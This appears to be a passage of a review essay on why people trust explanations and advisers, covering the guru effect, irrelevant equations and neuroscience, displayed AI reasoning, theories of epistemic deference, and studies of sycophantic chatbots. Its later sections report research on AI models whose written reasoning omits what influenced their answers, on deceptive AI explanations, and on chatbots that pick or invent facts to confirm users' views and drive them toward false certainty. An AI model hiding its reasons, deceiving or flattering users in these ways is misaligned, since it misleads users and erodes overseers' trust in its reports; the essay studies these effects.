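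This view doesn't assume that people want a conclusion to be true, so researchers can test it with conclusions nobody cares about. They take a claim, add something that resembles reasoning but doesn't support it, and see whether people judge the claim more favorably.

### Obscure writers, machines and fluent talkers

Obscure writing can improve a writer's reputation. In *The Guru Effect*, Sperber (2010) attributes this to the way people combine trust with interpretation. A reader who meets an obscure sentence by a stranger concludes that the stranger writes badly. If the same sentence comes from a thinker she reveres, she assumes it means something worthwhile and looks for a reading that fits that assumption. Finding one confirms her opinion of the thinker, although she may have supplied the idea herself. If she finds none, she can blame her own understanding and keep her opinion. Sperber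 argues that the effect can escalate in a group, because each reader's admiration gives the next reader another reason to think there is something to admire.

Boudry (2014), in *The Dark Side of the Loon (1)*, introduces a case study of obscure writing, carried out with the philosopher Filip Buekens, on the French psychiatrist Jacques Lacan. Some readers revere Lacan's work for its insight, and others dismiss it as impenetrable nonsense. Charity towards the author can get a reader started on such a text, and the effort she has already put in can keep her going, since deciding that the text means little would mean that her effort was wasted. By then she wants the text to be profound, as well as trusting its author. The case is useful as an illustration of the guru effect but weaker as evidence for it, because anyone who thinks Lacan was profound will say that his followers have simply understood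 him.

The guru effect depends on a text being hard to follow, but the buyer's paragraph about mileage and equipment was easy. Two other shortcuts fit her case better. S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher, proposed in 2008 that people use a "machine heuristic", presuming that a machine is objective and accurate because it is a machine. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, review research that partly supports this idea. People sometimes prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's, particularly in analytical and predictive tasks, where they see machines as more objective or consistent.

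People quite easily give up the presumption that an algorithm is objective. Yasseri and colleagues also report that people are less willing to accept AI in healthcare, criminal justice and moral questions, and that they may start to discount an algorithm after seeing it make a few errors. In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's school experiments, members of the public followed an algorithm's scores about as rarely as consultants' scores. Pricing a car is a predictive task, so the buyer may well have presumed that the system was objective, but we shouldn't expect the word "algorithm" to persuade people in every setting.

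The other shortcut is to take fluency or length as a sign of knowledge. This works fairly well with people. Someone who talks easily about gearboxes has probably spent time around them, and someone who writes three pages on a car has probably looked at it for longer than someone who writes a line. The shortcut fails with language models because they write fluently about almost everything, including subjects they often get wrong. Yasseri and colleagues note that fluent language can make these systems appear knowledgeable but does not show that they understand anything the way people do.

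### Irrelevant equations

Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics to social science in mid-career and came to suspect that his new colleagues were too impressed by equations. For the experiment in *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012), he recruited 200 American adults online who reported having a postgraduate degree and experience reading research. Each participant read abstracts taken from two real papers and rated the quality of each study from 0 to 100. One abstract described food sharing among the Meriam, an island people of the Torres Strait, and the other described how a criminal record affects job applicants.

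Eriksson added a sentence to one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence announced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation he had adapted from a paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else the symbols could have stood for. The abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher on average, but the gain depended on the reader's training.

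| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

Only the last two gains were statistically significant. The equation impressed participants who had read over 100 research reports at least as much as it impressed those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson thinks people without mathematical skills couldn't evaluate the equation, but he didn't test those skills, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

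The average gain of 4.7 points is small compared with the variation among participants, whose gains had a standard deviation of 21 points. Participants may also have had good reason to be impressed. According to the extra sentence, the researchers had developed a model, which takes additional work, and a sociologist who can't follow the equation may reasonably assume that whoever wrote the abstract had a purpose in including it. Eriksson also had no group that saw an extra sentence without mathematics, so some of the gain may have come from adding a sentence of any kind.

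### Irrelevant neuroscience

Research on explanations in psychology went further in separating length from content. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by an explanation. Some explanations were good, and others were bad because they merely restated the finding. Discover's *Critiquing a Classic* gives an example of a bad one: people like dogs because they have a preference for domestic canines. Both kinds appeared with and without a logically irrelevant reference to the brain.

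People without training in neuroscience rated the explanations higher when they mentioned the brain, and the difference was largest for the circular ones. Students taking a neuroscience course also rated them higher. Experts didn't, and they judged the good explanations to be worse with the neuroscience added.

The versions with neuroscience were also longer, which alone might have explained the result. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) therefore wrote long and short versions of each explanation for *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*. Students and online workers rated how satisfying they found each explanation, from −3 to +3. Mentioning the brain raised the average rating from 0.11 to 0.34. Extra length that added no useful information raised it from 0.12 to 0.34, and the two effects were independent. Replacing a circular explanation with a good one raised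 the average from −0.13 to 0.58, about three times the increase from either mentioning the brain or adding length.

That finding counts against the view that the appearance of reasoning is enough by itself, and it fits Sperber and colleagues' argument that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. These mechanisms are imperfect, however. In a second experiment, 255 people chose between a good explanation and a bad one. They generally picked the good one, but not when only the bad one mentioned the brain.

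A third experiment, with 159 people, compared technical terms with plain references to the brain and found no difference. If people were responding to a scientific look, the jargon should have impressed them more. Other researchers had already found that padding an explanation with social psychology didn't raise its rating. So participants may have mistakenly believed that a mental event isn't properly explained until someone says what the brain is doing. A person with that belief would be misjudging the explanation's content rather than being swayed by its form.

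Research has given little support to the claim that pictures of brains are even more persuasive. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, tried to build on a well-known finding that brain images make a text more credible. When their attempts failed, they ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people. Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, reviewed this research and found little evidence that brain images have undue influence. They also point out that an image can convey information, in which case people ought to find it more persuasive than no image.

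The effect of written neuroscience has held up better. Several teams have replicated it, one with the original materials and others with mock news articles. Across 60 experiments in 28 publications, the average effect is mild and varies widely. It is stronger when researchers ask how satisfying an explanation is, or how well people think they have understood it, than when they ask how convincing it is or what verdict a jury should reach. An irrelevant detail about the brain seems to increase people's feeling of understanding more than their agreement. The buyer's paragraph may have given her that feeling too, but the experiments on satisfaction can't show whether it would have been enough to make her buy the car.

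### Reasons that say nothing

A request can also come with a reason that is worded like an explanation but adds no information. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had someone ask people about to use a university photocopier to let them go first. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if given no reason, 94% if the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the person said "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier.

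Textbooks often leave out the second half of the experiment, which tested a larger request. When the person asking had 20 pages to copy, 24% agreed if they heard no reason, 42% if they heard about the rush, and 24% if they heard the empty reason, which therefore made no difference. People were also deciding whether to be polite, and they could step aside without believing anything. The experiment is better evidence that people don't listen closely to small requests than that they accept empty arguments.

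Malin Eiband and her colleagues (2019) applied the idea to software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They built a prototype that recommended meals and tested it with 30 people. One group got no explanations for the recommendations, another got explanations that conveyed no information, and a third got real ones. The empty explanations produced levels of trust similar to the real ones. But with about ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a substantial difference. It also relied on people's own reports of trust, and people can say they trust a system whose recommendations they would ignore.

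A car buyer is more like the person facing 20 pages than the one facing five, because a wrong decision could cost her thousands of euros. If the system had written only "the price is reasonable because it is in line with what is reasonable", she would probably have noticed that the argument was circular. But the paragraph she read mentioned real features of the car, and she couldn't tell whether they justified the price.

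### Showing an AI system's reasoning

Many AI systems now show a version of the reasoning that precedes their answers. Developers introduced this reasoning to make answers more accurate, and showing it might also help users notice mistakes. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether it helps users in this way.

Their 752 participants acted as hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education and experience, and participants predicted whether the company would hire that person, using ten past decisions as a guide. The researchers had generated the correct answers with a formula. Participants first decided alone, then saw a recommendation from Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision but didn't learn during the task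 which ones were correct.

After 20 candidates, participants also began to see a rating for personality fit, which counted for more in the formula than either of the other ratings. The researchers told them that the AI system didn't have this rating. The system was more accurate than people when both had the same two ratings, but people were more accurate once they had the third, so they had good reason to overrule the system.

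A third of the participants saw only a spinner and the words "AI is thinking" before each recommendation. Another third saw one line of reasoning appear word by word and end in the recommendation. The rest saw three lines of reasoning that all ended in the same recommendation.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement, both have two ratings | Agreement, person has a third | Accuracy gained from the third rating |
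|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Long | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Seeing the reasoning made people agree with the system more in both halves of the experiment, although the result for brief reasoning in the first half was only marginally significant (p = .053). Brief and long reasoning did not differ in their effect on agreement. Participants who saw reasoning also benefited less from the third rating, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the display made them use their own knowledge less.

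These effects are small. In the second half, seeing the long reasoning changed fewer than one decision in 20, and people who saw no reasoning already agreed with the system more than three-quarters of the time. Much of that agreement may not have involved deference, since a person and a system looking at the same two ratings will often reach the same answer independently. The change in disagreement is more telling. Being able to read the reasoning reduced the share of decisions in which people disagreed with the system from 22.7% to 18.3%, a drop of about a fifth. Losing a fifth of staff objections could matter a great deal to a hospital or a court that relies on staff to catch a system's errors.

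Some of the shortfall of two or three points in accuracy may also reflect a better start rather than a loss. Chen and colleagues measure the improvement between the two halves. In the first half, where the system was the better judge, agreeing with it more made participants slightly more accurate, so they had less to gain in the second.

It is also unclear whether participants responded to the appearance of the reasoning or to its content. Readers could see that the system had compared a candidate sensibly with the past decisions, which is a fair reason to trust how it handled those two ratings. But the reasoning gave them no grounds to think that the system had accounted for the third. Participants did allow for the missing rating, but less so when they saw the reasoning. Agreement fell by about 9 points among those who saw it and by about 11 among those who did not. A group that read fluent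 reasoning based on a misreading of the past decisions would have helped to separate the two explanations.

### Longer and more misleading explanations

The finding that length made no difference seems to conflict with another experiment. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people a language model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

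The two results are compatible because confidence can rise without changing a decision. Someone who is 70% sure that a candidate will be hired makes the same choice as someone who is 85% sure. Chen and colleagues also gave the brief group a complete argument for the recommendation, so the two further arguments may have added little. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at judging the answers when the wording of the explanations matched the model's confidence. So people respond to length and also to expressions of doubt, which were too rare in the usual explanations.

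In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs About Misinformation More Often than Honest Explanations*, Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2025) had 589 people judge whether news headlines were true, with help from an AI system that was sometimes deceptive. A wrong verdict misled people more when it came with an explanation. Deceptive explanations even changed people's minds more than honest ones did, perhaps because a system that doesn't have to be accurate can pick whichever reason sounds best.

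But people found the explanations less credible when the conclusion didn't follow from the reasons. If only appearance mattered, a fluent but invalid argument would have been as convincing as a valid one. The arguments that misled people were valid but had false premises, like a depreciation estimate based on an odometer that the seller has wound back. People can notice a missing step just by paying attention, but to notice a false premise they need to know the relevant facts, and they usually consult an adviser because they don't.

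### Good arguments for the other side

Since people take some notice of the content of reasons, they may also care whether they share those reasons. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* with 121 people and eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. A questionnaire measured each person's values. Someone who put caring for others above achievement, for example, would be expected to favour the party.

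Each participant then saw confident, clearly argued replies from three AI advisers. For the person just described, one adviser recommended going to the party because being there shows care for the friend. The second recommended going because it would strengthen the person's reputation. The third recommended staying home because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself. Participants then said which adviser they would want to consult about a similar decision.

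Participants chose the adviser who matched only their values in 40% of cases, the one who matched both their values and their expected decision in 31%, and the one who matched only the decision in 29%. If people simply wanted their own inclination confirmed, the first of these should have been the least popular. But shared reasons alone don't explain the result, because participants showed no detectable preference between the two advisers who recommended the expected decision (p = .54). Park and colleagues suggest that people may like to consider an alternative when it comes with reasons they can respect.

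The preference weakened when participants picked advisers for new tasks, including some in which the adviser would write a message or act on their behalf. Their choices then shifted towards the adviser that matched both their values and their decision, because people who hand over a decision have to live with the result, which makes a good opposing argument riskier to accept than when they are only collecting opinions.

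The study has two relevant limits. The researchers inferred what people would decide from a questionnaire about general values, but a person who values kindness may still have planned to stay home and work. Participants also chose whom to consult and never had to follow anyone's advice, so they may have found the third adviser the most interesting and still gone to the party.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

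The buyer may read the system's paragraph closely and find nothing wrong with its argument for the price, but the system may have reached its verdict in some other way. Researchers call a model's displayed reasoning faithful when it reflects the process that produced the answer. Displayed reasoning is not guaranteed to be faithful. Developers train language models largely to produce good answers, so the written reasoning can leave out things that influenced the result.

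In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), the AI company Anthropic tested whether two models' written reasoning disclosed what had influenced their answers. Researchers asked each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and faithful reasoning would have mentioned it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1, from a Chinese company, did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left the hint out was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length was not a sign of candour in this test. Both models date from early 2025 and have had several successors, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

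The reasoning users see can be further removed from the original process. Chen and colleagues showed participants a streamlined rewrite of Gemini's raw reasoning, because commercial products such as ChatGPT also show abbreviated versions. They shortened it again for the group that saw brief reasoning.

If the buyer can confirm that similar cars sell for the same price, she has good grounds for thinking the price is fair, however the system reached its answer. Unfaithful reasoning becomes a problem when she can't check the claims and takes the careful steps as a sign that the system was careful. Suppose she had typed that she loved the car, and this tipped the system towards "reasonable". The paragraph would still have been about the registration year and the equipment, and she couldn't have told from reading it that her enthusiasm had affected the answer.

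### When an explanation is good evidence

One could defend the participants in these experiments by arguing that an explanation is usually evidence that an answer is right, since people who know a subject can give reasons more often than people who are guessing. On this view, participants who were swayed by an irrelevant equation applied a sound rule in a situation that an experimenter had designed to make it fail.

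The reply is a good one, and arithmetic shows how much an explanation can raise the chance that a verdict is right. Suppose the buyer's friends are right about cars half the time, and they explain 80% of their right verdicts in detail but only 40% of their wrong ones. Out of 100 verdicts, 40 will be right and explained, and 20 will be wrong and explained. An explained verdict therefore has a 40 in 60 chance of being right, or 67%, so she is correct to trust it more than one without an explanation.

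Suppose she then consults an AI system that is also right half the time but writes an equally good explanation for every verdict. All 100 verdicts come with explanations and 50 are right, so an explanation doesn't make a verdict more likely to be right. If she still gives explained verdicts a 67% chance of being right, she overtrusts the system by 17 percentage points because of a habit that worked well with people.

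Real systems fall between these cases. A wrong answer sometimes comes with a visible gap in the argument, as Danry and colleagues' participants noticed, and a reader who knows the subject will spot more of these gaps. That is probably why Eriksson's equation did not sway mathematicians and scientists, and references to the brain did not sway neuroscience experts. They can still use an explanation to tell a good answer from a bad one, while readers who lack their knowledge find both equally polished.

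The reply is a weaker defence of people who have been told about a specific flaw. The hiring managers knew that the system lacked the most important rating, but reading its reasoning still made them less likely to overrule it. However, they had little chance to correct this habit, because they never found out which of their decisions were right and so couldn't learn whether well-argued recommendations were any more accurate than poorly argued ones.

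## The view that deferring can be reasonable even when it misleads

The buyer couldn't check the system's reasons, but she could still compare how often it is right about cars with how often she is. According to the rational account, that comparison can justify dropping a doubt even when the doubt is correct.

### What a disagreement is worth

Suppose the buyer correctly judges whether a price is fair 70% of the time, and a mechanic does so 90% of the time. Their mistakes are independent, so her being wrong about a car makes him no more likely to be wrong about it. They disagree about a listing. With only two possible answers, either he is right and she is wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, or she is right and he is wrong, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The probability that he is right is therefore

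0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) ≈ 0.79

She should accept the mechanic's answer when they disagree, even though this will be a mistake about one time in five. Out of 100 listings, they would disagree about 34. She would be right about 27 of those if she always deferred, compared with 7 if she never did. She could not tell beforehand which 7 he would get wrong, though someone who heard only about those cases might think she trusted him blindly.

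If the adviser is right only half the time, the two probabilities become 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so the adviser has a 30% chance of being right and she should keep her own opinion. Only the adviser's accuracy has changed, so the case for deferring depends on what she has reason to believe about that accuracy. If she thinks he is equally likely to be a 90% adviser or a 50% one, his expected accuracy is 70%, the same as hers, and when they disagree, each is equally likely to be right.

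The calculation also depends on whether the second opinion is independent of the buyer's. If the mechanic agrees with her without having heard her opinion, the chance that they are both right is 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.03), or 95%. If a chatbot merely repeats the opinion she typed, the chance that she is right remains 70%. If she treats that repetition as an independent opinion, she can do the arithmetic correctly and still be overconfident by 25 percentage points.

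Her 70% is also an average, and she may know more than usual about a particular car. If she watched the seller wind back the odometer and is 99% sure that the price is too high, the mechanic's chance of being right falls to about 8%, assuming he didn't see that happen and is as accurate as usual.

### Letting an authority's view replace one's own

So far the buyer has added the mechanic's opinion to her own. Some philosophers think she should let it replace her own. Joseph Raz developed this idea for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief. Lackey (2018) sets out their arguments in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* before rejecting them. Zagzebski compares the believer to a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver may still have other reasons, such as being in a hurry or dreading a fine, but they no longer count towards her decision. Philosophers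 call a reason that sets others aside in this way preemptive.

Raz defends this view by comparing track records. Suppose someone knows that an authority makes fewer mistakes than he does, and gives its view extra weight without giving up his own. He becomes as accurate as the authority in cases where the extra weight changes his mind, but stays as inaccurate as before in the rest. He can match the authority's overall accuracy only by following it every time.

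Zagzebski also compares people with rats in experiments where a light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest. The rats always bet on green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to bet on green about 75% of the time, as if to match the pattern, so they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Another argument for replacement is that it can protect people from their own biases and motivated reasoning. Lackey imagines knowing that she is bad at recognising sexist remarks and that a colleague is good at it. If she weighs the colleague's judgement against her own, her prejudices will affect the weighing. The philosopher Paulina Sliwa, whom Lackey quotes, argues that someone who keeps reflecting after getting moral advice may rationalise it away. Similarly, a buyer who badly wants a car may do well to let the mechanic decide, because she can't trust herself to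 weigh his advice fairly.

### When an authority gives absurd advice

Lackey's main objection is that replacement takes away people's means of noticing an outrageous error. She imagines a churchgoer who regards her pastor as an authority on morality. He tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces her own reasons, she must set aside everything she knows about women, and without that knowledge it is hard to see how his claim could strike her as absurd.

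Zagzebski considers a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. The patient can stop treating him as an authority, because she presumably trusts her judgement of the doctor less than her belief that the dose is too high. Lackey replies that a patient who compares the doctor's advice with what she already knows is weighing reasons, which Zagzebski's theory forbids. Lackey adds that some communities go on revering authorities who teach appalling things.

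Lackey also thinks some policies are better than always following an authority, such as following it except when one knows it is wrong, or except when its claim is highly doubtful. The buyer who saw the seller tampering with the odometer would certainly do better with such an exception. But making exceptions improves accuracy only if people are right more often than the authority in those cases, and their feeling of certainty may be a poor guide to whether they are.

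Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, gives an example of how poor laypeople's judgment can be. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host opens another door, revealing no car, and offers the contestant the chance to switch to the remaining door. Switching raises the chance of winning from one in three to two in three, but about 85% of people in studies don't switch, because the odds seem equal to them. Grundmann also cites research by David Dunning suggesting that people who know little about a subject often can't tell how little they know. Expert claims are especially likely to seem absurd to them, because new knowledge often conflicts with what laypeople assume.

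Grundmann defends a narrower kind of replacement, which he compares to learning that a red lamp is lighting some objects. Their red appearance, however vivid, is then no longer a reason to think they are red. Constantin and Grundmann argue in *Epistemic Authority* that an expert has typically assessed the layperson's own evidence better than the layperson has, so the layperson should no longer rely on that evidence directly.

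On this version, people set aside only their reasons within the expert's field. The patient can't use her own views about medicine against the doctor, but she can use the fact that she has never heard of another doctor prescribing thousands of pills an hour. Grundmann also explains how an absurd claim could seem absurd to her. The reasons she has set aside are still in her mind, and they can make the advice feel wrong even though she shouldn't rely on them.

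Grundmann accepts that deferring can be rational even when it leads to a false belief. In his view, if the patient lives in an isolated community and can't find out what other doctors think, it may be rational for her to believe that she should take the pills, though she might want stronger evidence before acting on advice that could kill her. If the churchgoer has no access to other moral experts, she should believe the pastor. Lackey thinks that a theory with this result is wrong about rationality.

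The 79% figure in the mechanic example treats the buyer's opinion as independent evidence. If the mechanic has already considered everything she knows and reasons about it better, her dissent adds nothing, and his answer is still 90% likely to be right. So it makes sense for her to weigh her opinion against his when she may know something he doesn't, and otherwise to replace it with his. Grundmann accepts this limit, so even his theory would not have required Chen and colleagues' hiring managers to set aside the personality ratings, which they knew the AI system hadn't seen.

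Lackey proposes that we treat experts as advisers, as a jury treats expert witnesses for both sides. We can then judge them by how clearly they explain things, how well they answer challenges, and how attentively they listen, as well as by how reliable they are. But someone can have most of these qualities without being right, and language models can easily imitate them. The philosopher John Hardwig raised the related problem that a layperson often can't assess an expert's reasons at all. Lackey replies that someone who knows nothing about gunshot residue may still have plenty of evidence that a forensic scientist is reliable. This is a fair reply, but it makes the expert's accuracy decisive again.

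However, an accurate expert can still act in bad faith. *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* raises this worry about both the original and the modified versions of the theory. Hexsel replies that people can accept a limited version without making themselves vulnerable to such experts.

### Examples chosen to fit a guess

A chatbot can mislead a careful reasoner without exploiting anyone, if it chooses its evidence based on what the user has said and the user doesn't realise this. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths work out what happens to a user who reasons without mistakes and has no wish to confirm anything.

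The user has several hypotheses about how something works, and gives each hypothesis *h* a probability *p(h)*. She tells the chatbot one of them, *h\**, and is more likely to name those she thinks more probable. The chatbot replies with an example *d* of the kind that would be typical if *h\** were true. She assumes that the example comes from the real world and revises her beliefs with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability:

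new *p(h)* = *p(d | h) p(h)* / Σ *p(d | h′) p(h′)*

Here *p(d | h)* is the probability of seeing the example if *h* is true, and the sum runs over all her hypotheses. To find what she will believe on average, we multiply this result by the probability that the chatbot produces *d*, then add up over all possible examples. The chatbot produces *d* with probability Σ *p(d | h\*) p(h\*)*, which equals the denominator, so the two cancel and leave *p(d | h) p(h)*. Adding that up over all the examples gives *p(h)*, the probability she began with, so on average the conversation does not change her belief in *h*.

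Suppose she thinks rule A is 60% likely and rule B 40% likely, and that a certain kind of example turns up 80% of the time under A and 40% of the time under B. Seeing that kind raises her belief in A to 75%, and seeing any other kind lowers it to 33%. If the chatbot follows her guesses, the first kind turns up 64% of the time, and her average belief in A afterwards is 0.64 × 75% + 0.36 × 33%, still 60%. If B were true and the chatbot drew its examples from the world, the first kind would turn up only 40% of the time, and her average belief in A would fall to 50%.

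Individual users change their minds, though, and grow more certain. After a long enough conversation, about 60 of 100 such users would be nearly sure of A and about 40 nearly sure of B, whichever was true. The result about averages depends on how users choose what to say. If all 100 began by naming A because they thought it more likely, the first reply would raise their average belief in A to 67%, even if B were true.

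In their rule-discovery experiment, Batista and Griffiths told the 557 participants that 2, 4 and 6 fitted the hidden rule. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but many people suspect something more specific, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. After the first round, the sequences came from GPT-5.1, which had different instructions for different groups. If someone guessed "up by two", a chatbot told to confirm guesses might offer 8, 10, 12, while one told to contradict them might offer 2, 8, 14.

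| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random among even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the ordinary chatbot ended up about as ignorant of the rule, and about as confident, as people whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. Among those whose chatbot was instructed to flatter them but given no instructions about sequences, 11.8% found the rule. Every sequence fit the rule, so the chatbots misled people only by what they left out. People did better with random sequences than with sequences chosen to contradict their guesses, so evidence chosen without regard to a guess can apparently be more useful than evidence chosen against it.

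The difference in rule-finding between people whose guesses the chatbot confirmed and those it contradicted was in the predicted direction, but it wasn't statistically significant (p = .143). More people also dropped out when the sequences were random. About 16% of that group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. The dropouts can't explain the main result, because even if all of them had failed to find the rule, the random group's success rate would still have been about 25%.

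The experiment's results fit the model, but they don't show that the participants reasoned as perfectly as the imaginary user. Someone who skimmed the sequences and stuck with her first guess would also have failed to find the rule, and might have felt surer of that guess. The task also took only about five minutes.

### From even odds to near certainty

Some people have become convinced of outlandish things during long chatbot conversations, such as that they had made a great mathematical discovery. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a model to test whether this could happen to someone who reasons flawlessly.

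The user in the model wants to settle a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts out thinking each equally likely. In reality they are safe. The conversation lasts 100 rounds, and each round goes as follows:

1. The user states an opinion. If she thinks danger is 60% likely, there is a 60% chance that she says vaccines are dangerous.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts, which we can think of as the day's headlines. Each has a 3/5 chance of supporting the true answer and a 2/5 chance of supporting the false one.
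3. The chatbot reports one fact. When it is being impartial, it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. When it is being sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and makes something up if it has to. The sycophancy rate is the proportion of rounds in which it does this.
4. The user revises her belief, assuming that the chatbot is always impartial.

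A headline that supports danger has a 3/5 chance of appearing if vaccines are dangerous and a 2/5 chance if they are safe, so each one multiplies the user's odds of danger by 1.5. Each headline that supports safety divides them by 1.5. If the user starts at even odds, 11 more reports for danger than for safety bring the odds to about 86 to 1, or 98.9%, and a lead of 12 brings them to about 130 to 1, or 99.2%. A lead of 12 is therefore enough for what Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic spiral, in which the user reaches 99% confidence in the false answer.

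With an impartial chatbot this almost never happens. Three reports in five favour the truth, and the chance that the false answer ever gets 12 ahead is less than 1%. Sycophancy changes this because the user's opinion affects what she hears next. Suppose the sycophancy rate is 80%. At the start, the chance that the next report supports danger is 48%. If it does, the user thinks danger is 60% likely, which makes her more likely to say so, and the chance that the following report supports danger rises to 56%. By the time she is 90% sure of danger, it is 80%. A few misleading reports early on can therefore make a user nearly certain of the false answer, though the same process makes other users nearly certain of the truth.

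Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each sycophancy rate. Catastrophic spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot even at a rate of 10%. They occurred in half of all conversations at 100%, where the user hears only her own opinions. A chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also caused spirals, but fewer.

It isn't clear where real chatbots fall on this scale. Chandra and colleagues suggest a rough estimate of 50% to 70%, based on tests of several models by Fanous and colleagues in 2025. Batista and Griffiths report more detail from the same tests, which used medical and mathematical questions. The models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases, but went from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%. Neither percentage directly measures how often a chatbot picks the fact that suits its user.

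### Truthful chatbots and warned users

Companies could try to prevent spirals by stopping chatbots from making things up. In a second set of simulations, the sycophantic chatbot could report only true facts, but it chose the one that best suited the user. Spirals became less common, but at a sycophancy rate of 10% they were still significantly more frequent than with an impartial chatbot.

A truthful chatbot can support a user's false belief because it has two facts to choose from. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, each fact has a 40% chance of supporting her, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%. An impartial chatbot would give her a supporting fact only 40% of the time. Chandra and colleagues chose two facts to keep the simulation simple, but a real chatbot can draw on thousands. With only ten, the chance of finding at least one true fact that supports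 the false answer would be over 99%. The simulation may therefore make truthfulness look like a better safeguard than it is.

Warning users is another possibility. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its reports, but not how often the chatbot is sycophantic. She starts out thinking every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and estimates the rate and the answer to her question together. If the replies keep matching what she has just said, she concludes that the chatbot is sycophantic and gives its reports less weight.

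Warned users had far fewer catastrophic spirals than unwarned users at every rate of sycophancy. They still had significantly more than with an impartial chatbot when the rate was between 10% and 50%, but the number fell once the rate reached 60%, because such frequent sycophancy is easy to detect. The downside of their caution was that they stayed close to even odds with a highly sycophantic chatbot, because they had learned that its responses weren't very informative.

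Warned users still had more spirals with a truthful but sycophantic chatbot than with an impartial one when the sycophancy rate was 20% or higher. They were also more vulnerable to the truthful sycophantic chatbot than to one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues think this is because selected facts leave fewer statistical traces than invented ones.

The title's claim about "ideal Bayesians" covers two different situations. The warned user's assumptions are correct, and someone who reasons well from correct assumptions can't often be 99% sure of something false. Averaged over all the sycophancy rates she considers possible, this can happen in no more than about 1% of her conversations. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a small risk matters when a product has a billion users. But the high rates of catastrophic spirals, up to half, occur only among users who wrongly assume that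 the chatbot is impartial.

### Testing warnings on people

Real warnings are less thorough than the one in the simulation. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some saw no warning. Others saw a banner throughout the conversation with one of three messages: that the chatbot was AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that it might do so and such agreement had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

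The banner that only identified the chatbot as AI made no detectable difference. Both warnings about sycophancy lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their opinion of its objectivity, and their interest in using it again. But the warnings did not make people significantly less convinced that they were right in the quarrel or significantly more willing to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change what people think of a chatbot without reliably reducing its influence, and cite a similar finding about political conversations.

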